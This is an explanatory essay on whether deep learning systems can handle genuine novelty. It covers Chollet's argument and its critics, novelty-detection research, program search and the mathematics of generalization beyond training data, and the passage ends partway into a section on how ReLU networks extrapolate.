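# Can deep learning systems handle genuine novelty, and what would a mechanism for it require?

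## The claim that deep learning cannot handle novelty

In deep learning, a large network of simple arithmetic units learns a skill from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. This method underlies image recognition, machine translation and the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A number of researchers argue that such a network can store and blend what its training examples contained but has no mechanism for dealing with anything truly new. Some of them conclude that deep learning alone cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to learn whatever a person can.

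François Chollet makes the best-known version of the argument. He is an AI researcher who wrote the programming library Keras and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests of machine reasoning. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Thane Ruthenis, who both write about the risks of AI, reach similar conclusions for different reasons.

### How training works

A neural network is a formula that turns a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another list of numbers. It does this through many layers of multiplication and addition. The output depends on the formula's adjustable numbers, called weights. We write θ for all the weights and f(x; θ) for the output.

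Training starts from random weights and n examples, each an input xᵢ paired with a wanted output yᵢ. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's answer lies from the wanted one, and training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Deep learning models are usually trained by gradient descent. At each step, the software calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. For a language model, the input is text and the correct output is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so any text already contains the correct outputs. A base model is one trained this way on text, with no later training by trial and reward.

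Developers then normally freeze the weights, because one copy of the model serves many users, further training is expensive, and training on new material tends to damage older skills. A conversation with a chatbot therefore does not change its weights.

A model's training distribution consists of the kinds of examples it saw in training and their relative frequencies. An input is out of distribution if it differs from those examples in some respect, though it may be ordinary in others. For example, a sentence can have new wording but ordinary grammar. In this debate, interpolation loosely means answering for inputs that fall between known examples, and extrapolation means answering for inputs beyond them.

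A model with fixed weights can still change in some ways during use. If a prompt contains three English words with their equivalents in an invented code, a language model can often encode a fourth. Picking up a task from the prompt like this, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Reasoning models also write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski explains how developers make these models. The developers choose tasks that a computer can grade exactly, let the model attempt them at length, keep the chains that end in good answers, and train the model to reason more like that in general.

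### Chollet's argument

Chollet makes his case in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. It runs in four steps:

1. A trained network is a curve fitted to data. The curve has an enormous number of adjustable parameters, but the principle is that of drawing a smooth line through points on a graph.
2. A fitted curve is a store of information, a kind of database, and a static one, because the weights stop changing before use begins.
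3. The only thing anyone can do with a static database is look things up in it.
4. A task with no direct equivalent in the training data therefore defeats the network, however simple the task is.

Chollet counts an LLM's answer as retrieval even if nobody has written that text before. On his account, an LLM stores small text-processing programs as well as facts, and because the store is a continuous curve, it also contains everything in between. In his example, a user asks for an explanation of how to sort a list in Python in the voice of a pirate. The LLM uses the prompt to retrieve a piece of knowledge and then a style-changing program, which it runs.

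In-context learning seems to be a counterexample, since the model appears to learn a new skill from the prompt. Chollet replies that the model is retrieving and reapplying a function it memorized in training. On this view, an LLM's success depends on how familiar the type of problem is and hardly at all on its difficulty, so it may solve a hard problem of a common type but fail an easy one of an unknown type.

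Two of Chollet's examples have become standard. In the first, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classifies a sofa with a leopard-print cover as a leopard, because its training data contained leopards but no such sofas. In the second, ChatGPT was asked in the months after its release whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers weighs more, and it answered that they weigh the same. The trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the web, and the model gave the stock answer regardless of the numbers. Developers later patched such prompts, but Chollet describes the patching as a game of whack-a-mole that does not fix the cause. He thinks bigger models would not help either, because they are still curves fitted to data.

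Chollet also points out that the school method of addition is a discrete procedure, with carrying and place value, whereas a network is a chain of smooth transformations. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes, which he takes as a sign that it estimates answers from nearby sums and never learns the procedure. The textbook's account ends in spring 2025, so its figures for LLM errors date from then or earlier, but the argument is more general than those figures.

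The claim that deep learning cannot handle novelty draws on a scale of generalization that Chollet set out in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The lowest level is a program that handles only the cases its author listed. Local generalization is handling kinds of variation that the developers anticipated and the training data sampled densely, such as a cat photographed from a new angle. Broad generalization is handling situations nobody anticipated within one wide domain, as a domestic robot would if it made coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization is adapting to radically new situations with little or no data, which Chollet finds in humans and, to a lesser degree, in some other animals. He writes that a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, while people worked out the physics and needed one or a few.

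Chollet places deep networks at the level of local generalization, meaning that they can handle new inputs similar to those they were trained on. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, judged by the range of new situations it can master given its experience and built-in knowledge. By this definition, high skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it by adding training data.

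After 2024, Chollet made an exception to his argument for systems that adapt while working on a problem, either by updating their weights on it or by searching through many candidate solutions. The argument still applies to networks that only run forward from fixed weights. He credited OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. His preferred remedy is program synthesis, a form of search in which software looks for a program that fits the given examples.

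### Originating ideas, and points in a space

Benson-Tilsen argues that LLMs lack the ability to originate ideas. A mind can get an idea by copying it or by being its source, which he calls having the idea "originarily". He argues that children mostly do the second. A child forms the concept of a chair largely by itself and afterwards learns that the word "chair" goes with it. LLMs, in his view, take over concepts that people have already formed and written about. The idea does not have to be new to the world, so independently reinventing an idea fully counts as originating it.

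His earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes the resulting deficit. An LLM can combine its concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, within some scope. But it cannot rework a concept to fit a context where the old version fails, so at some point it stops recognizing new analogies, well before a human would. He doesn't expect the text that models learn from to help much. Mathematicians publish proofs and leave out the false starts and half-ideas that led to them, so the process of discovery is mostly absent from the data.

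Demski answered that current models are slightly creative, rather than not creative at all. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which a model trained only on an unnamed function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, because he thought the model had attached a label to elements it already had, which he considers the easy part. Their disagreement depends on whether inferring a rule from scattered data is a weak form of concept formation, which better training could strengthen, or a different activity.

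In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis proposes that an LLM's abilities form a set of separate points in the space of all problems, together with their immediate surroundings. The points are the problems whose solutions appear in the training data. This metaphor, which he credits to Cole Wyeth, explains a common complaint that a model excels at one task and fails at a closely related one that any person capable of the first could do. Ruthenis concedes that models generalize somewhat, but he thinks people overrate how much because they have a poor idea of what the training data contain. He also wrote that AI solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions.

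Chollet and Benson-Tilsen disagree about recombination. Chollet argues that a neural network on its own cannot assemble the abstractions it learned in training into a new program for a new problem. He thinks people handle novelty almost entirely this way, since almost everything that looks new to us is a rearrangement of familiar elements. Benson-Tilsen accepts that LLMs do a fair amount of recombination but says it is not enough.

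They also disagree about what would fix the problem. Chollet's objection no longer applies, at least in its absolute form, once a system learns or searches during use. Benson-Tilsen's still applies, because he expects that continued training of the present kind would need a lot of data to add more partial concepts and would still leave the model unable to reforge them. Ruthenis's claim is about degree, so a single surprising success would be only weak evidence against it, but a single success on a task with no counterpart in training would contradict the fourth step of Chollet's argument.

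### Adapting and inventing

The word "novelty" covers two abilities. Adaptation is coping with an unfamiliar situation, such as working out the rules of an unknown game by playing it. Invention is producing an idea or method that was not available before. Someone who learns a new card game has adapted without inventing anything. A program that tries millions of arrangements of a circuit and reports the best may have invented something, even though its programmers had planned for every situation it faced.

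Chollet's four steps mainly concern adaptation, but they also imply a limit on invention if inventing something means solving a problem that has no counterpart in the training data. A report from his foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), also links the two, stating that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained science fiction. The report accepts that AI systems had begun to produce new scientific results in fields their training covers well, so it distinguishes a new result within an existing framework from a new framework. Benson-Tilsen's example of a child forming the concept of a chair fits neither adaptation nor invention, because the child does more than cope with furniture but the concept already existed.

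### Which system the claim is about

"Deep learning cannot do this" may refer to a bare network, which answers directly from its fixed weights, to a reasoning model, or to a model inside a harness, which is the software that manages the model's memory, tools and repeated calls. A model in a harness is often paired with a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish good answers from bad ones, such as a test suite or a proof checker.

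The ARC Prize Foundation assesses base models, reasoning models and harnesses differently. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes base models as limited to memorization and interpolative retrieval. It credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, but says they can be used reliably only when the base model knows the domain well and the domain provides exact feedback on correctness. Harnesses built for a particular test go on a separate leaderboard, since a high score may reflect the intelligence of the people who designed the harness. The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. According to the paper, step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into a model.

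Scores on ARC Prize's own test of small, unexplained games depend heavily on how the model is run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with a standard harness that lets the model carry its notes forward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives 99.9% for the same model with OpenAI's harness. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI stopped discarding its reasoning after every move and summarized old material instead of cutting it off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test and allowing general settings open to every customer.

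Reasoning models also weaken the argument that because a network's weights are static, it can only look up what they store. Their weights are frozen too, but each line a reasoning model writes becomes part of the input for the next. It therefore draws on its weights thousands of times, with later lookups depending on earlier results, and it can detect a mistake and backtrack. Much of the dispute is about whether a long chain of lookups is itself only a lookup.

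### What each kind of evidence can test

Mathematics can help assess the first step by showing under what assumptions a curve fitted to data must go wrong away from that data, and what "away" must mean for the result to hold. Studies of network internals can help assess the second by showing whether the weights hold something like a table of remembered cases or a procedure that works on any input. These studies can also test Chollet's claim that in-context learning retrieves a stored function.

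The conclusion that networks fail on tasks without a counterpart in training is hard to test on commercial models. Nobody outside the company knows what was in the training data, so when a model succeeds, a defender of the conclusion can always suppose that the data included a counterpart. Researchers can rule this out by writing the entire training set themselves, but such experiments usually use small models and artificial tasks. Altered versions of familiar problems, like the ten kilos of steel, test Ruthenis's narrower question of how far a model's competence extends around a known problem. Benchmarks of unfamiliar tasks test adaptation directly, but their scores measure the whole system and give little evidence about why it failed.

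Testing whether deep learning can invent requires other evidence, namely expert judgments of ideas that models propose and discoveries made by working systems. If a model discovers something with the help of a verifier and a long search, that counts against the view that nothing built on deep learning can invent. It doesn't show what the network could have done alone, and Benson-Tilsen would still ask whether the system formed a new concept or combined old ones. Systems that update their weights during use can test whether being static is the problem. Chollet's diagnosis gains support if these systems adapt where frozen networks fail, and Benson-Tilsen's gains support if they improve but still cannot reforge a concept.

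## What a novelty mechanism would have to do

The claim that deep learning lacks a mechanism for novelty is hard to test until someone says what the mechanism would do. It would need four functions:

1. Notice that current knowledge does not fit the situation.
2. Generate candidate explanations or methods, including some that use new concepts.
3. Evaluate the candidates.
4. Retain what works, so that it is available next time.

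This list combines accounts of discovery, where someone is already looking for something new, with accounts of adaptation, where the world changes without warning.

In a 2026 talk, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), divided discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. A system produces different options, tests them and keeps using the ones that work. Sutton finds this pattern in evolution, the scientific method, planning and search. He includes no step for noticing, presumably because a scientist or a search program already has a goal and can detect that it hasn't been reached.

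In the work on adaptation, a system must first notice that something has changed. In 2019 the US military research agency DARPA started a research program called SAIL-ON, short for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. Its manager, Ted Senator, asked what a chess program would do if the board grew in the middle of a game, or if rooks began to move like bishops. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), he says the chess program would need to recognize that the world has changed, characterize the change, adapt its response and update its model of the world.

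*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) includes a separate step for evaluation, which Senator's list lacks. It divides an agent into a performance element that pursues goals, a monitoring element that compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic element that proposes causes and chooses among them, and a repair element that revises the agent's knowledge.

A system may be good at some of these functions and bad at others, and each kind of failure looks different from outside.

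### Noticing

SAIL-ON defined novelty relative to the agent. *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a physics-based test of how agents handle novelty, describes a situation as novel if it violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. The same event can therefore be novel for one agent and routine for another.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, give a more exact definition. Let E be the set of all world states the agent has met so far, and let D(w, w′) measure how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. A new state w′ is a world novelty if

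min D(w, w′) > δ

where the minimum runs over every w in E and δ is a threshold. In words, even the most similar past state differs from the new one by more than δ. An observation novelty passes the same test on what the agent's sensors report. An agent novelty is an input that the agent itself fails to match to anything it knows, or marks as new.

Novelty is imperceptible if the world has changed but the sensor readings do not show it. It is faux if the sensors or the agent signal a change that did not happen, as when a transmission glitch corrupts the picture of a familiar scene. It is ignored if the agent treats a new state as an old one. ChatGPT's early answer about steel and feathers looks like ignored novelty, since the unusual weight was in the prompt.

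Ignoring a novelty can be harmless. Boult and colleagues tested an agent on CartPole, a standard control task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent chose each push by simulating its effects, and it could not update its simulation. When they changed gravity or the length of the pole, within reasonable limits, the agent performed as well as before, even though its simulation used the wrong values. When they added a constant sideways force on the cart, its performance fell, because this change affected which push was correct.

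The SAIL-ON program ran until 2023, with ten teams building agents and six others inventing changes to image recognition tasks and to games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds. The evaluators hid the changes so that the builders couldn't prepare for them. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes separate scores for detection and recovery. One detection score is the share of trials in which the agent reports a change only after it happens. One recovery score divides the agent's performance after the change by a standard agent's performance before it. If the standard agent won 80% of its games before the change and the tested agent wins 60% afterwards, the score is 0.75.

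Recovery did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately, partly because some agents used methods that the change did not affect. Good performance in a changed world is therefore weak evidence that a system noticed the change. Because the agents already knew the tasks that were changed, we can also learn little from the result about whether someone could invent a new theory without noticing what is wrong with the old one.

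When a system fails to notice that a problem is new, it confidently uses an old method and gives an answer that would be right in the familiar case. A tester can check for this failure by pointing out what has changed. If the system then solves the problem, the only thing it lacked was the ability to notice the change.

### Generating candidates

In Langley's example, an underwater vehicle starts to veer to the right, and the cause may be a cross current or a misaligned propeller. Each explanation requires a different repair, so the vehicle's software has to produce both before it can choose between them.

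Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, argues that a learner always needs some inductive bias, a built-in restriction on the hypotheses it considers or the order in which it tries them. The learner's existing knowledge supplies much of this bias, since a change usually affects only part of the world and the rest of what the learner knows remains correct.

Any such restriction also has a drawback. Boult and colleagues point out that a theory of novelty that lists the possible worlds and the ways of transforming them describes a closed world, and real novelty may fall outside it. Similarly, a system that builds hypotheses from a fixed list of parts may be unable to express the one it needs. But if the parts amount to a full programming language, the system can express almost any hypothesis that a computer could use, and the practical question is whether it can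 find the right one.

Chollet's preferred remedy, program synthesis, is a proposal for this function. In Deep Learning with Python, he notes that a network needs a huge number of examples to learn to sort five numbers and retraining to sort ten, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. If software could find that program by search, a couple of examples would be enough to check it.

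Chollet connects this contrast to two kinds of abstraction. One groups things by overall similarity, as when someone who has seen many beetles forms an idea of a typical one. The other looks for exactly shared structure, as when a programmer sees that two pieces of code do the same job and replaces both with one function. The first needs a lot of experience, while the second can start from two examples. He thinks deep learning is very good at the first and can barely do the second. He allows that the two lie on a spectrum, since a smooth curve with enough parameters can imitate a discrete procedure.

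Program synthesis is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Chollet proposes training a neural network on millions of successful searches so that it learns which programs are worth trying, much as a human programmer considers only a handful of approaches. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* shows that the guide need not be a neural network, using a program-search system that gets its hints from hand-written pattern-matchers.

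Researchers can test whether a system fails at generating candidates or at evaluating them by giving it a problem with checkable answers, drawing thousands of attempts, and checking them all. If none is correct, the system failed to generate a solution. If one is correct but the system submits a wrong one, it failed at evaluation. The number of attempts matters because blind guessing will eventually produce any short answer.

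### Evaluating

Sutton thinks ordinary generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images without testing their own output while running, mainly lacks evaluation. He says such a model imitates good material or produces random variations, but can't identify which variations are valuable. A good new idea may appear in its output and be lost because nothing selects it.

He gives several examples of systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo could evaluate whether a move in the board game Go raised its chance of winning. Its AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code can run the code it writes and check whether the tests pass. A person can also evaluate the results, as when a user picks the best of several generated pictures, but then the person and the model make the discovery together.

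AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also on the list but fits the account less well. It learned from protein structures that scientists had already determined, and it does not test its predictions against real proteins. Reasoning models fall somewhere in the middle of Sutton's distinction. They evaluate their output, but the evaluation comes from the same network that wrote the output and may share its errors. It is still unclear how far the approach extends beyond games, code and other tasks with clear tests.

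Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who studied creativity, described this difficulty in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). She writes that a computer can produce new combinations of stored ideas "until kingdom come", but discarding the worthless ones is hard because it takes the kind of background knowledge a person collects over a lifetime. Her example is Macbeth's description of sleep as something that knits up a torn sleeve. To see why the image works, a reader has to know that people knit to mend clothes as well as to make them, and that sleep mends a worried mind. In 2009 no AI system had a comparable stock of concepts. Large language models have since absorbed a great deal of such knowledge, so part of the obstacle has shrunk.

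A system that evaluates badly accepts wrong candidates or rejects right ones. It may do well on problems with an outside checker and much worse on problems of similar difficulty without one. If performance rises sharply when researchers add an outside checker and change nothing else, the system was already producing good candidates but failing to identify them.

### Retaining what works

A system that solves a new problem and then loses the solution has to solve it again when the problem returns. A chatbot with frozen weights loses its solutions when a conversation ends, unless the software around it saves notes.

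Langley's definition of the problem requires lasting change. He proposes to test agents by plotting their performance over time and marking each change in the environment. Performance should fall after each change and rise again as the agent adapts. An extended test would repeat an earlier change after a break. An agent that retained what it learned should recover faster the second time.

The system also has to retain what it learns without catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older skills. Sutton adds that a network may gradually lose its ability to learn at all. Its random starting weights give training varied material to work with, but most of that variety comes at the beginning, and the network's structure later becomes rigid. He wants networks that keep trying new internal structure and discarding what proves useless. His proposed design, Oak, is an agent that starts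 without specialist knowledge, learns from its own actions and builds increasingly abstract concepts from earlier ones. Oak depends on reliable continual learning, in which a system retains what it learns after deployment without losing earlier skills, and Sutton regards that as unsolved.

Chollet would store the lessons outside the network's weights. When a system writes similar code for several tasks, it would turn that code into one general subroutine and add it to a library that every copy of the system can use. Adding a subroutine doesn't overwrite the others, so this avoids one cause of forgetting, but the system has more to search through as the library grows.

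A system with poor retention may need as much effort for the tenth problem of a new kind as for the first, or it may lose older skills. A system can also retain too much, such as a false lesson from one lucky success.

### An illustration: searching with a concept missing

Suppose a system writes programs from 50 basic operations, called primitives, and exactly one six-step program solves its task. There are 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, possible six-step programs. A learned guide that left only five options at each step would reduce that number to 5⁶, or 15,625.

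Now suppose one of the six operations is missing from the list and has to be built from eight lower-level steps that are on it. The program then has 5 + 8 = 13 steps, and the unguided search covers 50¹³ programs, or about 1.2 × 10²². The table is based on a system that can test a million programs per second.

| Search | Programs to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps, no guide | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4 hours |
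| Six steps, five options per step | 15,625 | 0.02 seconds |
| Thirteen steps, no guide | 1.2 × 10²² | 390 million years |
| Thirteen steps, five options per step | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 20 minutes |
| The eight-step operation alone, no guide | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 15 months |
| Six steps with the new operation added, no guide | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 5 hours |

If the guide works as well as before, the system can search all 13-step programs in 20 minutes and doesn't need the missing concept. But the guide learned from earlier programs, and eight of the steps now form a sequence that may not have appeared in them, so the guide may be less reliable there. Suppose it keeps the right step among its five options 90% of the time in familiar parts of a program and 50% of the time in unfamiliar parts. The right program then survives the search with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%, in the original task and 0.9⁵ × 0.5⁸, or about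 0.2%, in the longer one.

Finding the missing operation first makes even an unguided search much easier. The system searches for an eight-step piece and then for a six-step program that uses it, so the sizes of the two searches add instead of multiplying. The total is about 300 million times smaller than 50¹³. This works only if the system can identify the eight-step piece as useful before the whole program works, which a search that scores only finished programs cannot do. Forming a concept therefore requires a way to evaluate parts, much as a mathematician can recognize a useful lemma (a smaller result on the way to a theorem) before proving the theorem.

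Keeping the new operation as a 51st primitive makes every later six-step search about 13% larger, but any later task that needs the operation can use it in one step. Without the new primitive, a program that needs the operation twice would take 20 steps, and the search would last about three years even with a guide that never made a mistake.

### Is every invention a recombination?

The missing operation in the example was itself a combination of things the system already had. This raises a common objection to the idea of a novelty mechanism, that if every invention rearranges existing parts, there is no separate ability for machines to lack. Chollet comes close to this position with his kaleidoscope hypothesis, which holds that almost everything new is a rearrangement of familiar elements, much as the toy makes endless patterns from a few glass beads. For example, someone from the 17th century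 who saw a jet plane might call it a loud metal bird.

Describing novelty as recombination is a useful starting point, but it doesn't explain how a system produces novelty. Chollet himself makes recombination only half of intelligence. The other half is extracting reusable abstractions from experience, so his account still needs a process that produces those abstractions.

Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style or theory and finds out what its rules allow. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. For example, chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the atoms in benzene form a ring, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.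 In the earlier *Precis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) calls transformational ideas "impossibilist" because the old way of thinking could not have produced them.

*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) turns this into a formal model. Its universe, U, contains every possible concept. One set of rules, R, defines the current conceptual space, C, within U. Another, T, determines how a particular creator moves around, and a third, E, assigns value to what the creator finds. If C were as large as U, there would be nothing to transform, because exploration could in principle reach every concept.

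In this model, the recombination objection proves less than it seems to. Every poem is a combination of letters and therefore a point in U, but that doesn't determine whether a given poet could write it. A system might fail to reach an idea because the rules exclude it from C, or because it lies inside C but T never reaches it. The 13-step program in the example was always inside the space, but an unguided search would not have reached it in practice.

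Some additions do make new things possible. A fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps can sort five numbers, but no fixed sequence can sort lists of every length. Adding a loop that repeats the comparisons and swaps until no pair is out of order lets a short program do it. Boden admits that no clear line separates fundamental changes of rules from trivial ones, because even a trivial change allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge which changes are fundamental. Wiggins adds that a hard-to-find idea within the existing rules may matter more than many changes to the rules.

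A new concept should still make other problems easier, whereas a one-off combination solves only one. After forming the concept, the system should be able to use it as a single unit in problems that look nothing like the first one. Those problems should take fewer attempts than before, and they should become hard again if researchers remove the concept. The concept may also change what the system already assumed, just as the ring overturned the assumption that all organic molecules were strings. This last effect is the closest to what Benson-Tilsen means by reworking a concept.

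Applying these tests to a language model requires knowing which concepts it already had. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and she treats the first kind as the one that needs explaining. A system that comes up with benzene's ring structure without having been trained on it has done what Kekulé did, at least in this respect. The training data of a model trained on most of the public web almost certainly describes benzene, so the same answer from that model would be very little evidence that it can form new concepts.

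## What mathematics shows about generalizing beyond the data

Chollet starts from the premise that a trained network is a curve fitted to data. Mathematicians can prove theorems about how such curves behave where there are no data, and about what a network could compute with the right weights. But each theorem depends on its assumptions, and some of the theorems apply to people as much as to networks.

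### Every learner needs assumptions

Suppose a learner has to predict a yes-or-no answer from three yes-or-no facts, which makes eight possible cases. If it has seen the answers to six of them, four combinations of answers for the other two fit the data equally well. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both cases right under one combination, one case right under two, and neither under the last. Averaged over the four combinations, it gets one of the two cases right, the same as tossing a coin.

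The no-free-lunch theorems, associated with David Wolpert and William Macready, extend this result to problems of any size. No learner beats any other on cases it hasn't seen when performance is averaged over every possible pattern. A learner can do better only by assuming that some patterns are more likely than others, which is the inductive bias that Langley says every learner needs.

The average gives every pattern equal weight, and almost all patterns are noise. Our world has regularities, so a learner with suitable assumptions can do very well in it. People also make such assumptions, for example that objects persist when out of sight. The theorems therefore rule out any learner that works in every conceivable world, whether or not it uses deep learning.

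### An ideal learner that no computer can run

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a learner with very weak assumptions. It considers every computer program that would output the data seen so far, and it favors short programs. The probability it gives to a string of data x is proportional to

Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over all programs p that output x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict what comes next, the learner combines the predictions of all the programs that fit, according to their weights.

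Suppose the data are 1, 4, 9, 16. One short program prints the square numbers forever. Another prints the squares up to 16 and then zeros, so it has to store the stopping point. If that takes 20 extra bits, the second program gets about a millionth of the first one's weight, and the learner gives 25 a high probability of coming next.

This learner's hypotheses include the right one as long as some program can generate the pattern. But no computer can implement the learner exactly, because calculating the weights requires knowing which programs eventually output the data. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will finish or run forever. A computer can approximate the sum by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close the approximation is.

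Even this ideal has a bias, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes that length by at most the length of a translator between them, which doesn't grow with the data. The choice of language therefore hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it can determine the prediction when there are only three or four examples, as in an unfamiliar puzzle.

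The blog post *Solomonoff Prior and the Inductive Limits of Deep Learning* argues from these facts that deep learning cannot reach AGI. Its reason is that practical learners need narrower assumptions than Solomonoff's, so someone can always design a problem that defeats them. This is true of every method a computer can run, including Chollet's program search. The post also defines general intelligence as the ability to solve every problem that has a solution, a standard that people don't meet either.

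### What counts as interpolation?

A more specific complaint is that networks only interpolate. The usual geometric definition of interpolation uses the convex hull of the training examples. If the examples were pins on a flat board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A network interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

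*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that, under this definition, generalizing from data that vary in many independent ways requires extrapolation even when the new inputs come from the same source as the training data. This is because in many dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies near its boundary. The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area, but 99.4% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. A new point is therefore almost always more extreme than the training points in some direction.

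Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a theorem by Bárány and Füredi to show how much data interpolation would need. Take N points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull tends to 1 if

N > 2^(d/2)/d

and to 0 if N is below that threshold. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ samples.

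The theorem describes a limit for large d, and real images don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. With a network trained on ImageNet, they turned each image into 512 numbers, then kept a random selection of those numbers. When they kept 10 numbers per image, 90% of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30.

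Deep networks classify most such test images correctly, although nearly all of the images lie outside the hull. The claim that they only interpolate is therefore false in this sense, and defending it requires a different definition of "interpolate".

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) proposes testing for extrapolation in a different space. If two training examples lie at the ends of an arc, a point halfway along the arc is between them in an ordinary sense, but it counts as extrapolation because their convex hull contains only the straight line joining them. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and photographs, then used a second network that could follow such curves to compress the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Eight numbers or fewer were enough to preserve the accuracy,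 and in that compressed space nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

When Bonnasse-Gahot represented each image with 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training examples. Whether an image was inside mattered little, and its distance from the nearest training example better predicted whether the network would make a mistake. This fits Chollet's description of networks as capable of local generalization.

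However, compression can mislead. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and found that eight common methods for drawing such data in two dimensions all lost this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's measure also involves some circularity, because the network creates the space in which distance is measured. If the network has learned to place an oddly lit cat near other cats, their closeness is a result of training. To show that networks succeed only near their training data, researchers need a measure of distance that they choose before the test and that doesn't depend on the network.

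### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, use the convex hull to define what LLMs cannot reliably do. They place a task beyond the horizon if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data do not contain.
- It concerns information that became available only after training.

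The hull condition cannot mark the limit of what networks can do, because nearly all of Balestriero and colleagues' test images meet it and networks handle most of them. Kimuya and colleagues also leave open which numbers should represent the data, suggesting token embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) or a network's internal features. This choice matters because routine tasks fall beyond the horizon if the representation has dozens of dimensions, while Bonnasse-Gahot's results suggest that hardly any ordinary input does if it has only a handful.

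The paper's experiment did find a real failure. Kimuya and colleagues had a model of the GPT-5.2 class write programs to generate voltage and current readings for a short circuit with diodes, then compared the output with measurements from a real circuit. Real sensors are noisy, so the measured readings departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms. The generated readings departed by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, effectively zero, because the program calculated one reading from the other. Even when the prompt included the full experimental procedure, the model kept the voltage below 0.3 volts and missed the range in which the diodes take effect.

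The convex hull may not explain the failure. Kimuya and colleagues argue that no mixture of texts about resistors, diodes and noise would add up to this experiment, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the hull of the model's training data to check this. A simpler possible explanation for the missing noise is that the model had learned about sensor noise, a standard textbook subject, but failed to apply it.

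### How a network continues a curve

A simpler example shows a fitted curve going wrong. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit can put a bend in the network's output, which is straight between bends and stays straight beyond the last one.

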